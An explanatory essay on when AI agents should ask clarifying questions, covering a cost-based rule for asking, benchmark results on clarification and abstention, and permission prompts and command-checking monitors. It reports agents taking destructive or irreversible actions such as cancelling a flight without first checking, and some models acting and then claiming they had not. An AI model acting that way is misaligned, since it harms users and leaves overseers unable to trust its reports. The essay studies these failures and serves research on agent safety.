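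By this rule, the agents with the least certain targets should nearly always have asked. Their guesses were right 8.6% of the time, so a two-minute question was worth asking if a mistake would lose more than about 2.2 minutes. Their indifference to shared, live systems also matters under this rule, because L, the loss from a mistake, is much larger there. Agents should ask more often on those systems even if they are no less sure of the target.

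### Mistakes that can be undone

If the user can undo a mistake, L is only the time it takes to notice and repair it. If the deleted database has a backup that takes 15 minutes to restore, an agent that is 99% sure can go ahead, because guessing loses 0.15 minutes on average.

This works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the user catches nine mistakes in ten and the tenth still loses them 600 minutes, the average loss per mistake is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 600 = 73.5 minutes. An agent that is 99% sure should still go ahead, but one that is 90% sure should ask. An agent can also reduce L, the time lost to a mistake, by making a backup or by archiving a branch instead of deleting it. This may take less of the user's time than answering a question. But a backup doesn't help if it is lost along with the original, as happened with PocketOS's database.

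### Answers that don't help

A question is less useful if the user can't answer it or the agent can't use the answer. If h is the chance that the answer leads the agent to the right action when its guess is wrong, the agent should ask when h × (1 − p) × L is greater than c. For the 99% sure agent and the ten-hour mistake, h has to be above one-third.

A clarifying question can teach an agent something about the user without helping it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller when she has to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline she prefers would not.

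Poor questions may do harm. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents handling simulated retail and airline customers a small model that could ask clarifying questions. Without it, the agents completed 15.4% of tasks on average. With an untrained version, which asked about four questions per task, they completed 14.9%. With a version trained to ask informative questions, which asked 1.3 per task, they completed 17.8%. The test had only 165 tasks, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence, but nothing suggests that the extra questions helped.

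### Agents that are too sure

The rule also depends on a good estimate of p. Suppose an agent believes it is 99% sure when it is really right 90% of the time, and a mistake would lose 100 minutes. It expects to lose 1 minute on average by guessing, so it goes ahead. It really loses 10 on average, which is 8 more than the 2 minutes it would have spent asking. An agent that underestimates its chances wastes at most the 2 minutes of an unnecessary question, so underestimating is safer when mistakes are serious. Few agents could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, yet with a ten-hour mistake, under the rule they should ask at 99% and act at 99.9%. An agent that had no idea of its chances could limit its worst regret, as Clara's friend did with the flats.

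Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be overconfident, and argues that a single confidence score combines two kinds of uncertainty. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts, or because the user never gave a size. It needs to ask the user only about the missing size. Matsnev therefore had agents report how sure they were of their next action separately from how incomplete the request seemed, and ask when it seemed incomplete enough.

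He tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. On the household tasks, agents using the separate scores did 73% better than agents using a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when necessary and only when necessary. But his agents ask at the same level of doubt however serious the consequences of the next action would be, so the method improves the estimate of p and does not account for L.

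### Questions that people can answer

For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from the problem reports in a standard collection of programming tasks. Agents that could ask the user about the gaps performed up to 74% better than agents that couldn't. This best-case figure doesn't show which questions helped.

In a later study of the same kind of task, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from reports and compared how often an agent then fixed the problem. Its overall success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Losing the error message or similar evidence of the failure seemed to reduce success the most, followed by losing details of how to make the fix, though the estimates overlapped too much for a firm ranking.

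They also looked at which questions a user could answer, counting a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do:

| Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace (the program's record of where it failed) | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
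| Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this | Describe your entire architecture |

They used these findings to train Clariti, a small model that asks questions before an agent starts work. They then compared it with larger models on 250 reports with missing details, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
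| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 41.6% |

Clariti's questions recovered about three-quarters of the fixes lost to missing details. It fixed only three more reports than GPT-5, so the important difference is that it asked fewer questions. At 2 minutes each, its questions take 6 minutes and raise the chance of a fix by 14.4 percentage points, so they are worthwhile if a fix is worth more than about 42 minutes. GPT-5's questions are worthwhile only if a fix is worth more than about 77 minutes.

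When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the model asked 2.5 questions per report and the agent fixed only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than with no questions. Even Clariti's questions were answerable only 37% of the time. If h were 37%, asking about the database would be only just worth 2 minutes. Real users may know more than they wrote in the report, or may have forgotten details by the time the agent asks.

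### The same task with and without a reason to stop

An agent could score well on incomplete requests by asking every time, but it would be useless in practice. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory evidence or a failed tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or never acting scores zero.

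Seventeen models averaged 45.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of the tasks they should leave alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and 65.4% on these two kinds of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Each model ran each task only once.

The models were no more likely to hold back when a task would have changed a system. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information. This result agrees with Ji and colleagues' finding that agents hardly respond to L, and covers a wider range of models, including stronger ones.

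Models made three kinds of mistake on tasks they should have left alone. In 19.7% of runs they went ahead without objecting. In 17.8% they did nothing harmful but didn't make clear that they had held back. In 2.6% they acted and then claimed that they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Asking at that point is too late, because the answer can't bring back the seat. When the warning appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool.

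### Training a model to value questions

Telling a model to ask when unsure isn't enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), a model was given questions about financial tables and could either answer or ask for clarification. It asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. A model of the same size, trained with rewards for asking about ambiguous questions and penalties for asking about clear ones, asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones.

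That is a large improvement, but most questions in the collection are clear. If 16% are ambiguous, as in the whole collection, then in every thousand questions the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so six in ten of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. This may be acceptable to someone reading accounts, but not to someone who has to answer an agent all day.

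The training also rewards asking about any ambiguous question, even if a wrong guess would do no harm. CLEAT, a method by Huang and colleagues, instead measures how much a question helps the agent. They run the agent several times from the same point in a conversation after making it ask the question, and several times without making it ask. The difference between the average scores is the question's value to that agent. A second, smaller program learns to predict this value, and the agent asks only if the prediction is above zero.

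This directly measures what the rule calculates from p, L, h and c, so nobody has to estimate them separately. It also accounts for an agent that wouldn't use the answer well. The value changes during training as the agent gets better at using answers and at managing without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictions, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with this method had the highest average score in all ten tests when compared with 13 other methods. On a travel task it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, and it correctly judged whether an instruction lacked details 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. Many other gains were small, such as 35.0% against 33.3% for airline customer service. The users were simulated, and the agent chose from a fixed set of possible questions. The method also accounts only for harms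 that the test penalizes. If a test doesn't mark an agent down for deleting the wrong database, the agent won't learn to ask first.

### Permission

The companies that build these agents have also written rules about when an agent should ask for clarification. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told them to make a sensible attempt at a somewhat unclear request and state their assumptions, but to ask if the request was too unclear to attempt. They also told agents to work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the side effects an agent may cause and when it must pause for approval. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when it is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for people can take a lot of time in long tasks, it says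 Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. But it adds that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

The constitution's advice is close to the rule for asking, but it describes L and c in words instead of measuring them in minutes. The Model Spec puts more weight on what the user agreed to beforehand, which helps only if the user thought of the relevant limit. Neither document specifies how unclear an instruction can be before it is too unclear, so a model has to judge this for itself, as Montana's drivers had to judge a reasonable speed.

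Advice to pause before a destructive action helps only if models follow it, and small models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed little such caution in tests by Ji and colleagues. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 50.0% of runs on contained systems and 46.8% of runs on shared, live ones. Codex with Codex-5.1-mini acted in 47.4% and 48.8%, respectively.

Companies have published little about how often their agents stop to ask for clarification. In a February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks the agent did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This doesn't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

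Agents can also ask for permission before they run a command. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of these prompts. If each takes 10 seconds to read, users spend about 2.4 minutes for every command they reject, which is worth the time if some of those commands would have deleted a database. But people who approve nearly everything may stop reading, and then the prompts take little time but prevent few mistakes. A permission prompt such as "May I delete this branch?" helps only if the user notices that it is the wrong branch, whereas a clarifying question such as "Which of these three branches do you mean?" makes them choose.

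One way to interrupt people less is to have separate software check each command before it runs. One such program looks for evidence in the user's request, the tools' documentation and the agent's earlier steps that the user wanted the command. In one set of tests it missed 2.1% of the commands the user hadn't wanted, while a language model that simply judged each command missed 44.3%. In a set of office tasks the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. The program also interrupted fewer of the office tasks that the agent was completing correctly, 13.0% compared with 31.2%.

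Ji and colleagues recommend that people keep approving changes to shared, live systems, and that the operating system block the most destructive commands or require confirmation from outside the agent. They also think the easiest step a user can take is to name the exact object to change.
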